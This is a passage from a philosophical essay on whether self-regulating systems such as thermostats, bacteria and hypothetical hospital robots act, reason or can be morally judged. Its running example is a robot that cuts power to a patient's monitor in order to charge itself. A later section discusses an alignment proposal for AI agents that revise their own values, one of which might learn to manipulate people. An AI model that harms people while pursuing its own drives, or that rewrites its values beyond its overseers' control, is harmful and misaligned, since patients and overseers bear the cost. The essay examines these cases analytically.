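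Needs of this kind may not be the right test of whether something acts. They explain how things can go well or badly for a bacterium, which seems to bear at least as much on whether it could be a moral patient as on whether it acts. Someone who thinks the robot acts could accept everything Barandiaran and his colleagues point out about life and deny only that agency requires life.

Researchers disagree about whether even bacteria are agents. The philosopher Fermín Fulda holds that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines, but do not respond to rational norms in the open-ended way that thinking agents do. He defines their agency as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for behaviour that their surroundings offer. Some biologists object that calling a bacterium an agent explains nothing, because natural selection already explains why it behaves as if it had goals, and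 the label adds no testable predictions.

### Explaining a system as an agent

Daniel Dennett's approach does not require us to find agency inside the system. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett counted as an intentional system anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance.

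A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but we can make the same prediction more easily from the design stance. In his essay *True Believers*, Dennett pointed out that the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about the device ties its "belief" to rooms. He then imagined adding to it, for instance by giving it vision to notice shivering occupants. With each addition, its internal states could be about fewer things. Dennett saw no sharp point at which it would begin to have real beliefs.

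The intentional stance becomes more useful from robot A to robot C. Suppose that nurses always unplug the robot from one socket after a few seconds. If we treat the robot as wanting charge and knowing what the nurses do, we would expect it to use a different socket. This prediction is wrong for robot A, which keeps going to the nearest live socket. It is right for robot B only after several failures, and may be right for robot C as soon as its model of the ward includes the nurses' habits.

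Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) uses Dennett's method but draws a different conclusion. For Dennett, a system is intentional if its behaviour can be predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of a capacity the system really has, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. His standard is also higher, because he thinks we should count a system as making choices only if that explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative.

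By "free will" List means a combination of three capacities, and nothing that would break the laws of nature:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of such states. By these definitions alone, even a thermostat might have a belief (its temperature reading) and a desire (its dial setting). List excludes it because we can explain everything it does mechanically. A bacterium might be excluded for a similar reason if chemistry explains its swimming well enough.

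List argues that a system can have alternative possibilities even if it runs on a deterministic program. Suppose we know only that robot C is low on charge and that its model contains two live sockets. Given that description, C could go to either socket, although a complete record of its memory and sensors would leave only one possibility. List thinks the coarser description is the relevant one when it belongs to our best explanation of the system as an agent. This condition is essential because a coarse description of a falling die also leaves six results open, even though the die doesn't choose among them.

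An intentional state causally controls an action only if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would have performed it with the same state in similar circumstances. If robot C had not planned to charge at the bedside, it would not have gone there. If it had made the same plan on a similar night, it would have gone, even with slightly different voltages in its circuits. So where the robot goes depends on its plan rather than on the exact electrical state of its processor.

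These conditions allow for instinct. List says the evaluation of options can be anything from slow deliberation to something "fast and instinctive". List also accepts that agency can lie dormant, as in a hibernating animal, so the robot isn't disqualified if it stands idle for hours while its variables are in range. Robot A fails the conditions because a few rules explain its behaviour completely, so we gain nothing by also attributing choices to it.

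Robot C is harder to classify because it resembles a chess computer, which List excludes. The chess computer compares the available moves and picks the one that scores best on its objective function, a formula for how good a position is. List says that we could instead describe it, without mentioning choice, as a system that follows a rule taking each position to exactly one next position. But for most positions, the only practical way to find the next position is to work out which move scores best. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the objective function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation.

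The same doubt applies to robot C, whose objective function is its drive. In a corridor with two sockets, a small table could explain what the robot does without mentioning plans. On a busy ward, where people and equipment keep moving, the table would be unmanageably large, and List grants agency where complexity makes a non-intentional explanation impracticable. But it would be odd if moving an unchanged robot from the corridor to the ward turned it into an agent. List can reply that the ward only gives us better evidence of a capacity the robot already had. In that case, we cannot conclude that the robot lacks the capacity because a small table explains what it does in the corridor, or that the chess computer lacks it because it can be redescribed.

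### Learning and grades of agency

Semler cites Patrick Butlin (2023) for the minimal view that simple reinforcement learning systems are agents, which would also include robot B. Butlin's reason is that such a system produces an output because of what that output has led to before, so robot B's useful movements are not accidental. Butlin also argues that systems that use a model to search ahead, as robot C does, can act for reasons in a modest sense. Robot C's reason might be that one socket will restore its charge sooner than another, though it doesn't follow that the robot can judge whether that reason is good enough.

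A different way to compare these systems is to look at how they process information, whatever they are made of. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input. A Class II system has internal states that record something of the past, but its way of transforming inputs never changes. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes as a result of what the system has done. Leaving out random error, they write this as:

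Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ]

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here, I is the input, R is the response, T is the transformation that turns I into R, and G is the rule that updates T after each response. Kagan and colleagues propose that only a Class III system can be an agent, though being Class III may not be enough.

They have some trouble classifying thermostats. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. In their simulation of a Class I thermostat, a regular timer switches the device whatever the input is, so it has no feedback and regulates nothing. By their own test for memory, most real thermostats seem to belong in Class II. The test is whether the same input can give different outputs depending on what came before, so that a graph of output against input forms a loop. A thermostat that turns the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5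 °C meets this test, because at 20 °C the heater is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling.

The thermostat is not an agent in either class, and neither is robot A. Robots B and C are in Class III because experience changes how they respond. Ashby's homeostat is also in Class III, because its own behaviour could reset its switches. A bacterium probably belongs there too, since its receptors become less sensitive to a chemical that stays at the same level.

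A homeostatic system can evidently belong to Class III. Kagan and colleagues' example of the class is an electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity and baseline to keep the long-run average and variability of its internal state near target values. The component does not learn, in their sense, and few people would call it an agent. Class III membership is therefore a weak condition, which is a reason to treat it as at most necessary for agency.

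Fourie's typology sorts agency by kind, whereas Kagan and colleagues rank systems by complexity. He asks whether agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company that signs a contract is a collective, legal, non-human agent, and this combination is well established. Fourie includes individual, moral, non-human agency among the combinations he calls controversial, and he thinks it unlikely that any AI technology has it. The typology shows that a court could one day treat the hospital robot as a legal agent without implying anything about its capacity for moral action, but it does not help to decide whether the robot acts.

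The table gives the verdicts that seem most plausible on each account. Several are extensions to cases that the original authors did not discuss.

| What agency requires | Thermostat | Bacterium | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance by the whole system (Frankfurt, with Buehler's conjecture) | No | Probably | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinated functioning of a whole organism (Burge) | No | Probably | Only if machines can qualify | Only if machines can qualify | Only if machines can qualify |
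| Individuality, asymmetry and norms of its own (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Useful prediction from beliefs and desires (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Choice as clearly the best explanation (List) | No | Probably not | No | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Class III processing, as a necessary condition (Kagan and colleagues) | Not met | Probably met | Not met | Met | Met |

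### Whether minimal agency is too cheap

A standard objection to minimal accounts is that they count too many things as agents. If a thermostat acts, then so does a toilet cistern, whose float closes the valve when the water is high enough, and calling something an agent no longer tells us much about it. Of the accounts in the table, only Dennett's is clearly open to this objection, and he would say that we learn very little about a thermostat by treating it as an agent. The others exclude the thermostat, either because it has no needs of its own, because a mechanical explanation is good enough, or because its rules never change. Robot B's rules do change, but it has no needs of its own, so accounts that all exclude the thermostat can still differ on machines that learn.

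Defenders of minimal accounts can reply that agency is necessary but not sufficient for being open to moral judgement. Semler, for example, thinks moral agency probably requires both minimal agency and the more sophisticated kind that lets someone act for moral reasons. List likewise treats choice-making agency as a precondition of moral responsibility, one that great apes plausibly meet without being morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders use more inclusive criteria and count some mindless agents as moral agents, but this is a further claim about morality, which someone can reject while accepting a minimal account of action.

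Kagan and colleagues add that even Class III agency "does not necessarily confer moral status", which they reserve for conscious agents. They mean the status of a moral patient, so on their view we do not necessarily owe an adaptive electronic component anything. This leaves open whether the component, or robot B, could do wrong.

The reply to the objection is sound, but it makes the sceptic's first premise less useful. The premise seems obvious if "acts" has a weak sense that excludes cases like floods and rumbling stomachs, where nobody is doing anything. On several of the accounts, robots B and C act in that sense, and robot A may too. The sceptic could use a stricter sense, such as List's, to exclude robot A immediately, but then the premise is no longer obvious. It would mean that a system that guides its own movements is as far beyond judgement as a flood, just because a short list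 of rules explains what it does. That needs an argument, and the natural one is that such a system cannot act on reasons it can examine, which the sceptic's other two premises already claim.

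## What separates instinct from reasoned action

If robots B and C act at all, whether we can judge them morally may depend on what kind of action they can take. The sceptic's third premise was that a system running only on homeostatic, instinct-like principles cannot act on reasons it can examine. Philosophers have long separated reasoned action from animal behaviour, but they draw the line in different places. Robot C, which plans how to stay charged and cool but never considers whether to, is close to the line on some accounts and far below it on others.

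### Choice and principle

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice "involves a reason and thought". A toddler who reaches for a biscuit, for example, acts voluntarily without choosing to. Adults do the same when they act on the spur of the moment.

Robot C may come close to choosing in Aristotle's sense. He defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power", and he takes it to concern the means to an end. Robot C compares sockets as ways of restoring its charge and goes to the one its model ranks highest. It never deliberates about whether to restore its charge, but the definition doesn't require this, so having fixed ends doesn't rule out choice. Anyone who wants to exclude robot C on Aristotle's grounds would have to argue that its search is not thought or that its drive is not desire.

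Aristotle's distinction may also leave animals open to some moral judgement. He wrote that people praise and blame voluntary feelings and actions, and Carron argues that this covers what children and animals cause through their own conscious activity. That would make them responsible for an act when they do it, though not over time. If this reading is right, a sceptic who relies on Aristotle for premise (3) may have to give up premise (2), that only an agent who can examine its reasons is open to judgement. The reading would apply to the robots only if their activity were conscious.

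Kant draws a stricter line. In a passage of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the course handout *Kant on the Will, Again* (2023) discusses, he wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws, meaning on principles. A dropped cup falls as the law of gravity requires without representing that law. A porter who thinks that medical equipment comes first, and concludes that his heater must wait, derives his action from a principle he has in mind. Kant calls the capacity to act on principles the will, and he identifies it with practical reason because deriving actions from laws takes reason.

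Read literally, Kant's condition is easy to meet. An engineer could replace robot A's wiring with a stored sentence, "When charge is low, go to the nearest live socket", and a program that reads the sentence and works out how to turn the wheels. The robot would then derive its movements from a representation of a rule. But the sentence would have the same function as the wiring, and the robot could not doubt either one. Kant presumably meant something more, and Korsgaard, who works in his tradition, has tried to explain what.

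### Korsgaard on instinct

Kant's view has trouble explaining how animals can act. Kohler explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals* that it makes rational principles a condition of acting, so a bat that chases an insect would not be acting. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard keeps Kant's framework but allows that animals like the bat can act.

For Korsgaard, to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* identifies two requirements for this. You must take suitable means to the end, which Korsgaard calls efficacy, and your behaviour must result from your own activity and not just from forces at work in you, which she calls autonomy. A bat hunting an insect can meet both requirements without knowing that they exist. It can catch the insect or miss it, so it can be more or less efficacious. Its autonomy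 is harder to identify, and Korsgaard looks for it in the structure of instinct.

Korsgaard (2004) holds in *Fellow Creatures* that every action involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is a representation that makes it occur to the agent to act, by presenting something as desirable or to be avoided. The principle determines what the agent does in response. A cat whose principle is to chase small scurrying creatures sees a mouse as something to chase. A person whose principle is to help those in need sees a stranger in need as someone to help. The principle also explains why the agent has the incentive at all. A cow has no principle of chasing small creatures, so a scurrying mouse gives it no incentive to chase.

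An animal's principles are its instincts. Korsgaard describes an instinct as a link between a kind of representation and a "primitively normative response", an automatic sense that the situation calls for a certain action. This sense distinguishes an action from a reaction with a mental cause. The smell of a pie can make someone salivate and go to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action, because the person takes it to be an appropriate thing to do. Korsgaard thinks a hungry animal draws some such connection too, though she admits it is hard to say exactly how.

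A cat can be autonomous because the sight of a mouse moves it through its instincts, which on Korsgaard's view are its will. If the sight moved its legs directly, Kohler observes, the cat would be a puppet of its own perceptions. Instead, the cat moves itself, in the sense that its own nature supplies the principles on which it moves, though it did not choose them.

An animal that learns still acts on instinct in this sense. After a puppy has met a porcupine and a beehive, it sees both as things to avoid. Korsgaard calls the puppy intelligent because it can add to its stock of responses, but it cannot assess them. Its new response to beehives works in the same way as those it was born with. Kohler gives the example of an animal that can choose between hiding places but cannot control what makes one worth choosing. Robots B and C have the same limitation. B learns which sockets restore its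 charge and C predicts its charge, but neither can consider what makes charge worth having.

The robots may not even have instincts as Korsgaard understands them. She distinguishes animals from plants and artefacts because an animal represents its surroundings and guides itself by that representation. Robot C's model of the ward might meet that condition, but it is much less clear that the robot has anything like the sense that a response is appropriate. Its turn towards the socket could be more like salivating than like going to the kitchen. If anything, this doubt strengthens the sceptic's case, because a system that lacks instinct is no closer to acting on reasons than one that has it.

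### Reflective distance

A dog lying beside a heater sees it as something warm to lie beside. A cold porter carrying a heater sees a socket as somewhere to plug it in, but he can also be aware that he is cold and that being cold inclines him to use the socket. Korsgaard calls this being conscious of the ground of an action as a ground. Once he notices the inclination, he can ask whether he should act on it. The dog cannot ask this because it never attends to the principle on which it acts.

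Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, calls the gap between an inclination and the action "reflective distance". Something that would cause another animal to act becomes a consideration that a person can accept or reject. If he accepts it, he treats it as a reason, which Korsgaard defines as a ground of belief or action that the person has endorsed. She stresses that reflective distance is a burden as well as a power. A porter who feels cold, for example, can't just let the cold move him. Even if he plugs in a heater with little thought, he has decided to treat being cold as reason enough.

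The porter needs some way to tell a good reason from a bad one. Kant's test is whether he could will that everyone act on the whole principle, "I will do this act for the sake of that end". The porter might want warmth badly enough to use a lead without checking what else it powers, but he could hardly want everyone to do the same, since he may one day be the patient.

In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) argues that morality depends on what she calls normative self-government, the ability to act because one thinks one ought to. She says that some biologists and anthropologists neglect this ability when they claim to have found the beginnings of morality in the altruistic behaviour of apes. Normative self-government concerns the form of a motive more than its content. An ape and a nurse might each share food with a companion because the companion is hungry, but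 the nurse could also share it because she thought she ought to, even on a day when she felt no sympathy.

The distinction matters for the hospital robot because engineers could easily make its instincts more helpful to patients. They could add the patient's oxygen level to its regulated variables, so that it left the monitor alone and fetched a nurse whenever the level fell. It would then be a far better robot to have on a ward, but it could no more question the new set point than the old ones, and it would not be acting on the thought that it ought to help.

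Korsgaard speculates that normative self-government began when our ancestors internalised the dominance instincts, roughly as if each animal had come to hold a dominant animal's authority over itself. Mihailov disagrees, arguing that how and when dominance inhibits behaviour, properly examined, shows not even a minimal normative element. A low-ranking ape that leaves fruit for a dominant one might only be afraid. Although the dispute is about history, Korsgaard's view matters for premise (3), because if reason grew out of instinct, a system that starts with only instincts need not stay that way.

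The change may also have been gradual. Korsgaard allows that some sophisticated animals may be aware that they and their fellows find certain things desirable or frightening, which is already a small step back from the desire or the fear. She treats which creatures are rational as an empirical question, and accepts that her distinctions may be too coarse for the facts. Kohler welcomes this gradualism but doubts that many Kantians would. Robot C is still a clear case of instinct, because its model covers the ward, the sockets and perhaps the nurses, but does not represent its own drive as something that moves it.

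One possible objection to Korsgaard is that she asks for too much self-consciousness. Tim Scanlon, Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz, among others, hold that reasons are facts that count in favour of a belief or an action, and that we use reason to recognise these facts and respond to them correctly. The danger to the patient would then be a reason not to use the socket, whether or not anyone had endorsed it. On this view, a reasoner may need to attend more to the facts than to its own mind. But the robot would still have to recognise the danger as counting against what it was about to do, and a dark monitor matters to robot C only if it brings a nurse to the plug.

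### The wanton

Harry Frankfurt drew a similar line in a 1971 article, without Kant's connection between reason and morality. People have desires about their desires. A therapist might want to feel a craving for drugs to understand her patients, without wanting to take any. But often people want a particular desire to move them to act, as when a smoker wants his desire to stay healthy to determine whether he smokes. Frankfurt called these wants second-order volitions. According to the teaching notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, he held that a person necessarily has them, and he called an agent without them a wanton. A wanton acts on his desires but "does not care about his will", meaning that he has no preference about which desires move him.

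Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, but his craving is too strong. The other, a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. Both men take the drug, so an observer might see no difference between them, although only the unwilling addict has acted on a desire he was trying to resist.

According to Frankfurt, a wanton can reason and deliberate about how to get what he wants, which makes him a close match for robot C. When robot C is hot and short of charge, its two needs compete, and its objective function determines which prevails. The robot has no further preference about the outcome, so it could not be an unwilling addict. It is a wanton if its states of need count as desires, and something less if they don't.

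Engineers could easily give robot C something that looked like a second-order volition without making it care about its will. Suppose they add a regulator that records which need has determined the robot's movements, and adjusts the weights so that heat prevails over charge in 60 per cent of conflicts. The system now has a state directed at which of its drives moves it, and works to achieve the set ratio. But the regulator is just one more drive, whose target is the balance between the other two.

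This is also a problem for Frankfurt's account of people. If a second-order volition is only another desire, it is unclear why it should represent the person any more than the craving does. A third level would raise the same question. Korsgaard answers that a person decides whether a desire gives them a reason, which is different from having a further desire about it. If she is right, no number of levels of desire is enough for reasoned action, so finding them in a machine would not by itself show that it reasons.

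### Acting without thinking

Much of what people do looks no more reflective than what robot B does. A porter who has worked on the ward for twenty years leaves his trolley clear of the fire door every night while thinking about football. If reasoned action required him to deliberate each time, most of what he does at work would count as instinct.

People often act without examining their reasons. The usual reply is that they could examine them if someone asked. Reasoned action requires this capacity but not its constant use, just as a driver can guide a car while letting it coast downhill. Korsgaard discusses a related worry, that people do not normally employ rational principles consciously even when they are reasoning. A woman who sees rain and takes an umbrella thinks about the rain, not about her belief that it is raining or the principle of taking means to her ends. Korsgaard points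 out that people can become aware of such principles and still follow the reasoning, as philosophers do when they tell each other that one commitment requires another.

"Could" here means "could without being rebuilt", since engineers could also rebuild robot C to give it the power to reflect. The porter only needs someone to raise a question. If a colleague tells him that a wheelchair can't get past his trolley, he can see at once why that matters and leave the trolley somewhere else, even though he lost nothing by leaving it there. Robot B would change its parking place only after losing charge or overheating in the old one. As far as anyone knows, even the *Sphex* wasps that eventually stopped repeating their inspections did so without seeing an objection to the routine.

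The reply does not cover every unreflective act. In Nomy Arpaly's example, Huckleberry Finn helps a runaway slave although he believes, on reflection, that he shouldn't. This case is harder because Huck can reflect but reaches the wrong conclusion.

### Reason as an instinct

David Hume would have doubted that the porter's reflection is so different from the wasp's routine. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that experience works on animals only through custom, and that the same is true of people. A dog that has been whipped cringes when its master raises the whip, and a person who has burned a hand expects the next flame to burn too, though neither has an argument that the future will resemble the past. Hume wrote that people marvel at the instincts of animals without noticing that their own reason is "a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls".

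Korsgaard distinguishes reason from what she calls intelligence, the forming of new connections through experience. An intelligent animal comes to expect one thing when it perceives another, while a rational animal is also aware that it is inclined to treat one as evidence of the other, and can ask whether it should. She thinks Hume described intelligence very well but mistook it for reason.

This answers Hume's description but not the worry behind it. Someone who asks whether to trust the evidence relies on further habits of thought that they also did not choose. At some point a reasoner must use a way of thinking that nothing more basic supports. If an instinct is any way of responding that we did not choose and cannot ultimately justify, Hume may be right that reason is one.

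But an instinct-like principle, as defined here, is also one that the system cannot question, and Hume's own work is a counterexample to the claim that human reason is instinct-like in that sense. He noticed that he expected the future to resemble the past, asked what justified the expectation, and concluded that no argument did, yet he still expected bread to nourish him. So a person can question a principle that they cannot give up. A wasp cannot question its principles, and this is the difference that matters for premise (3). Hume does establish that a reasoner may have built-in principles, perhaps very many, so finding such principles in a machine is not enough to show that it cannot reason.

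### When the set point is a norm

A stronger challenge to the premise is the idea that reasoning is itself a kind of regulation. Kelkar uses "homeostasis" broadly, so that planned behaviour counts as reflexive behaviour at a higher level. As the case of the porter's promise showed, calling every goal a variable with a target tells us little. But in Kelkar's design, unlike in robots A, B and C, higher levels of the hierarchy can change the targets of lower ones and the system can acquire new targets from experience, so its ends are not all fixed in advance.

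A system can change its target without rejecting the old one for a reason. Kelkar uses fever as an example of control from above. When an infection injures tissue, the immune system produces chemicals that travel to the brain and raise the target for body temperature. The body then works to reach a temperature it would have resisted the day before. There may be a good reason for the higher target, but that reason takes effect through evolution and chemistry, without anything in the patient's brain considering whether 39 °C would be better.

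Suppose, then, that the regulated variable is a norm of reasoning. Robot D has a list of commitments and beliefs, and its drive is the number of conflicts among them, with a set point of zero. Late one night the list includes these three items:

- Never cut the power to a patient's equipment.
- When charge is low, use the nearest live socket.
- Using the nearest live socket will cut the power to a patient's monitor.

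When its charge is low, the robot finds one conflict, so its drive is 1. Suspending the rule about the nearest socket reduces the drive to zero and earns a reward of 1. The robot would earn the same reward by deleting its commitment to patients or its record of what the socket will do to the monitor, because each of these changes also removes the conflict. The drive therefore gives the robot no basis for choosing among the three, although suspending the rule looks like someone seeing a reason not to do what they were about to do.

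The problem resembles one in the philosophy of rationality. John Broome has proposed that rational requirements forbid certain combinations of attitudes without saying which attitude to give up. Korsgaard objects that such requirements could not guide anyone's thinking. She imagines a cook who has fried tomatoes and mushrooms and asks whether to add salt. A chef who shared Broome's view would tell the cook either to add salt or to have put in olives earlier by mistake, which would not help the cook decide. For Korsgaard, being rational means following a requirement as an instruction, not just having attitudes that happen to satisfy it.

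A designer could make robot D more reliable by attaching a penalty to each change. If the penalty is 0.1 for suspending the socket rule, 5 for deleting the belief and 10 for deleting the commitment to patients, the robot will suspend the rule and spare the monitor, because only that change leaves it with a net gain. It then conforms to the sensible norm that one should give up a convenience before a patient's safety or an awkward truth. But so far it only conforms to that norm, since the penalties shape its conduct as the dial shapes the thermostat's.

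The robot might also represent the norm. It could store the sentence "A patient's safety outweighs my convenience", check each plan against it, and display a warning that charging here would break it. This would let the robot apply the norm to situations its designers had not foreseen, such as a ventilator on a trolley in the corridor, and let the staff see which norm it was using. The robot would then satisfy a literal reading of Kant's condition, but it could do all this equally well with a norm that put its own convenience first.

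Revising the norm for a reason is more demanding, because the robot would have to change the norm in response to something that bears on whether it is a good norm, and be ready to change it back if that turned out to be false. Suppose robot D has a rule never to use any socket beside a bed. It learns that some of these sockets power only reading lamps, sees that the rule forbids more than the patients' safety requires, and relaxes it. The next day it finds a feeding pump plugged in beside one of the lamps and restores the ban on that socket. An engineer's edit would not be revision in this sense, and neither would the random resetting of the switches in Ashby's homeostat.

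The sceptic can reply that the real set point has only moved up a level. Robot D revises its rule about sockets to keep patients safe, but it cannot question the goal of patient safety. If the engineers let it question that too, it will do so by some further standard, which will itself be fixed. However many levels they add, the robot will always have a highest set point that it cannot question.

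Human reasoners may also have at least one standard that they cannot abandon. Korsgaard argues that the principles of reason hold a mind together, and that without them it would be a mere heap of unrelated ideas. Kohler describes Korsgaard's standard for all agency as self-constitution, "perseverance of the self, so to speak". That sounds much like a set point, and people could not abandon it if a thinker who gave up coherence altogether would no longer be thinking.

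But they can question it. Niko Kolodny has argued that people have no general reason to conform to the requirements of rationality, and he presumably tried to make the argument coherent. Like Hume, he could examine a standard while relying on it. Robot D would need to be able to do the same with whatever standard it uses to revise the others.

There also doesn't have to be a highest variable, because two standards can correct each other. Concern for moral patients might reveal the problem with pursuing coherence above all else, since one could achieve coherence by removing the patients from consideration. Coherence, in turn, might reveal favouritism in how someone cares for patients. Every standard could be revised in light of others, but never all of them at once.

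Ashby's homeostat had four magnets and no unit in charge. The magnets moved one another until they all settled, and no one supposes that they were exchanging reasons. Settling was the machine's only standard of success. A slave owner whose opinions were perfectly consistent might have felt just as settled, but he would have been wrong. A reasoner has to be able to ask whether it is right even when nothing feels out of place.

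A regulator could do this only if an objection could disturb it. Only changes in charge or temperature count as disturbances for robot C, whereas a reasoner can be disturbed by anything that bears on what to do, including a stranger's remark about someone else's wheelchair. It is hard to see how to build a regulator that can be disturbed by so many things, especially one in which an objection's weight depends on how good it is rather than on who raised it or how often, but the definition of a homeostatic system does not rule one out.

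### Agents that revise their own values

One design proposed in discussions of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals) aims directly at this sort of revision. Its proposer calls the result a "free agent". The motivation is close to Korsgaard's point about form and content. A machine that perfectly obeyed the rule "Do not harm any human" would be acting on its designer's understanding of good and bad, and might have none of its own.

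A free agent has a model of the world, like a map in which arrows represent actions that lead from one situation to another. The designer gives every situation a starting value, and the agent tends to move towards situations with higher values. It can also perform "mental actions", which change the contents of a private workspace, much as a person adds two numbers in their head. The agent learns what these actions do by trying them, just as it learns to move around. Over time it can combine them into reasoning, which may change what the agent values as well as how it pursues it.

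A hospital robot designed this way might at first value only a full battery and a low temperature. As it modelled its own behaviour, it might notice that it went to sockets because of how it was built, and that it could have gone elsewhere. It might then ask which places were worth going to, and come to value keeping the monitor on. People are thought to reach moral questions in a similar way, when they notice why they do things and wonder whether any of it is worth doing.

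The design does not specify how the contents of the workspace change the agent's values, which is the hardest step. If the agent raised the value of whatever conclusions had led to good results in the past, it would resemble robot B, with trains of thought in place of sockets. Its values would change through something that looked like reasoning, but not because of the reasons. The proposal is a sketch with no working program, so nobody can yet test whether the agent would reverse a change in its values on learning that its argument for the change was unsound. Its proposer also accepts that the agent might never learn to reason in surroundings too simple for reasoning to bring an advantage, and a ward with two sockets might be that simple.

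Critics have asked in what sense the agent is free, since one could describe the entire process, including the revisions, as the pursuit of a single fixed objective. This is true, but one could probably say the same of a person, and no one concludes that people never change their minds for a reason. Another objection is that the starting values matter a great deal. Some people with little concern for others reportedly use what they are taught about others' feelings to manipulate them better. A free agent that began without such concern might not reason its way to anything better. That would be a failing in its values, as it is for the porter who thinks about the monitor and warms his feet anyway, but it would not show that the agent had acted on instinct.

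Premise (3) describes the system as both homeostatic and instinct-like, but it rules out reasoned action almost entirely through the second term. An instinct-like principle is one that the system cannot question, so by definition a system with no other principles cannot act on reasons that it can examine. Robots A, B and C all fit this description, because even C's planning never extends to the rule that it should reduce its drive. Being homeostatic excludes reasoned action only in simple cases, where the regulated variables are things like charge and temperature and nothing else can count as an objection.

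A system can also reason even if all its parts are homeostatic. Many of the nerve cells in the porter's brain adjust their own sensitivity to keep their activity near a typical level, like the electronic component that Kagan and colleagues describe. The porter can still ask whether he should use the socket, though no single cell can evaluate whether its own level is the right one. An engineer who found only feedback loops inside a machine would therefore still have to find out what the machine as a whole could question.

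## Judgements that need no understanding: good functioning and right conduct

The sceptic's second premise was that an agent can be judged for an act only if it can act on reasons it can examine. This is plausible for blame, but people call a smoke alarm bad without asking whether it can examine anything. The ward's complaints that the hospital robot is badly made and that it should not have taken the bedside socket might not depend on that ability either. If either complaint is a moral judgement that fits the robot, the sceptic's argument fails.

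### Good wolves and good robots

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that facts about how a species lives give us standards for judging its members. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that feeds with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective as a wolf. A honeybee that finds nectar but does not perform the dance that directs other bees to it is defective as a bee.

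Foot drew on the work of Michael Thompson, who set out his view most fully in *Life and Action* (2008). Thompson pointed out that the sentence "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" describes how mayflies live, even though most mayflies die without breeding. A mayfly that never breeds falls short of that description. Foot added that falling short counts as a defect only if the feature matters to how the species feeds, protects itself or reproduces, so a wolf with one oddly coloured ear is unusual but not defective.

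Calling the wolf defective by Foot's standard is not a moral judgement, even though the wolf looks much like a human shirker and does not have to understand the standard. If it were, a newly hatched cuckoo would show virtue by pushing its hosts' eggs out of the nest. A chick that left the eggs alone would be defective by the same standard, because it would have to share its food and might starve.

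Foot did not think the wolf was morally at fault. She argued that moral judgements of people have the same structure as judgements of wolves and bees, but concern the rational will. On her view, a person is therefore morally defective if they fail to recognise reasons or to act on them. So for Foot, a judgement is moral because it concerns a capacity close to the one that premise (2) requires.

To apply her idea to the hospital robot, we have to decide what kind of thing it is. If it is a machine for keeping itself charged and cool, it did well that night, since it found a live socket when its usual one was dead. If it is a machine for carrying linen, it is a poor one, because it moves linen only when staff load it. If it is hospital equipment, it is dangerous. The robot's makers and buyers decide what it is for, and they can change their minds. We cannot choose what a wolf is in this way,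 so a biologist who called the free-riding wolf an excellent scavenger would be mistaken about wolves.

One could argue that the robot belongs to a kind regardless of what anyone wants from it, because everything it does serves its two variables. By that standard it was an excellent specimen, and the complaint that it is badly made is false. The complaint is true only by the hospital's standard, which measures how well the machine serves people's purposes. So the robot can be judged on how well it functions, but such judgements are no more moral judgements of the robot than "good cuckoo" is of a cuckoo.

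### A good of its own

The robot's upkeep might matter morally in another way. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that every living thing has a good of its own. A tree feels nothing, but drought harms it and rain benefits it, because its activities all tend towards its survival and growth. Taylor thought this gave living things a claim to respect. He excluded machines because their goals come from the people who make them.

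Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, doubts that Taylor's conditions exclude machines, since some software also pursues goals. John Basl makes a related objection in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019). If a tree has no desires, something else must determine what its parts and activities are for. A common answer is selection. Roots are for taking up water because taking up water kept earlier trees with such roots alive. But designers also select parts for what they do. An old thermostat contains a metal strip because the strip bends as it warms and opens a switch. If a history of selection gives the tree a good of its own, it seems to give the thermostat one as well, and we could then harm a thermostat by leaving it in a damp cellar. Basl concludes that having a good of this sort is not enough to make something matter morally.

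Defenders of Taylor can reply that a vine builds and repairs itself, as Barandiaran and his colleagues require of an agent, whereas a thermostat does not. This would exclude the hospital robot too, unless someone builds one that can make its own parts. This reply is stronger than saying that designers select a thermostat's parts for their own benefit, because growers bred seedless grapevines for the benefit of eaters, and a drought still harms those vines.

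Floridi accepts the conclusion that Basl treats as a warning. He replaces "can be benefited or harmed" with "can be enhanced or damaged", and infers that everything, including a stone and a data file, has some intrinsic value and deserves some respect, though other considerations can easily override it. On this view, the staff would owe the robot some respect, but they would also owe some to the extension lead.

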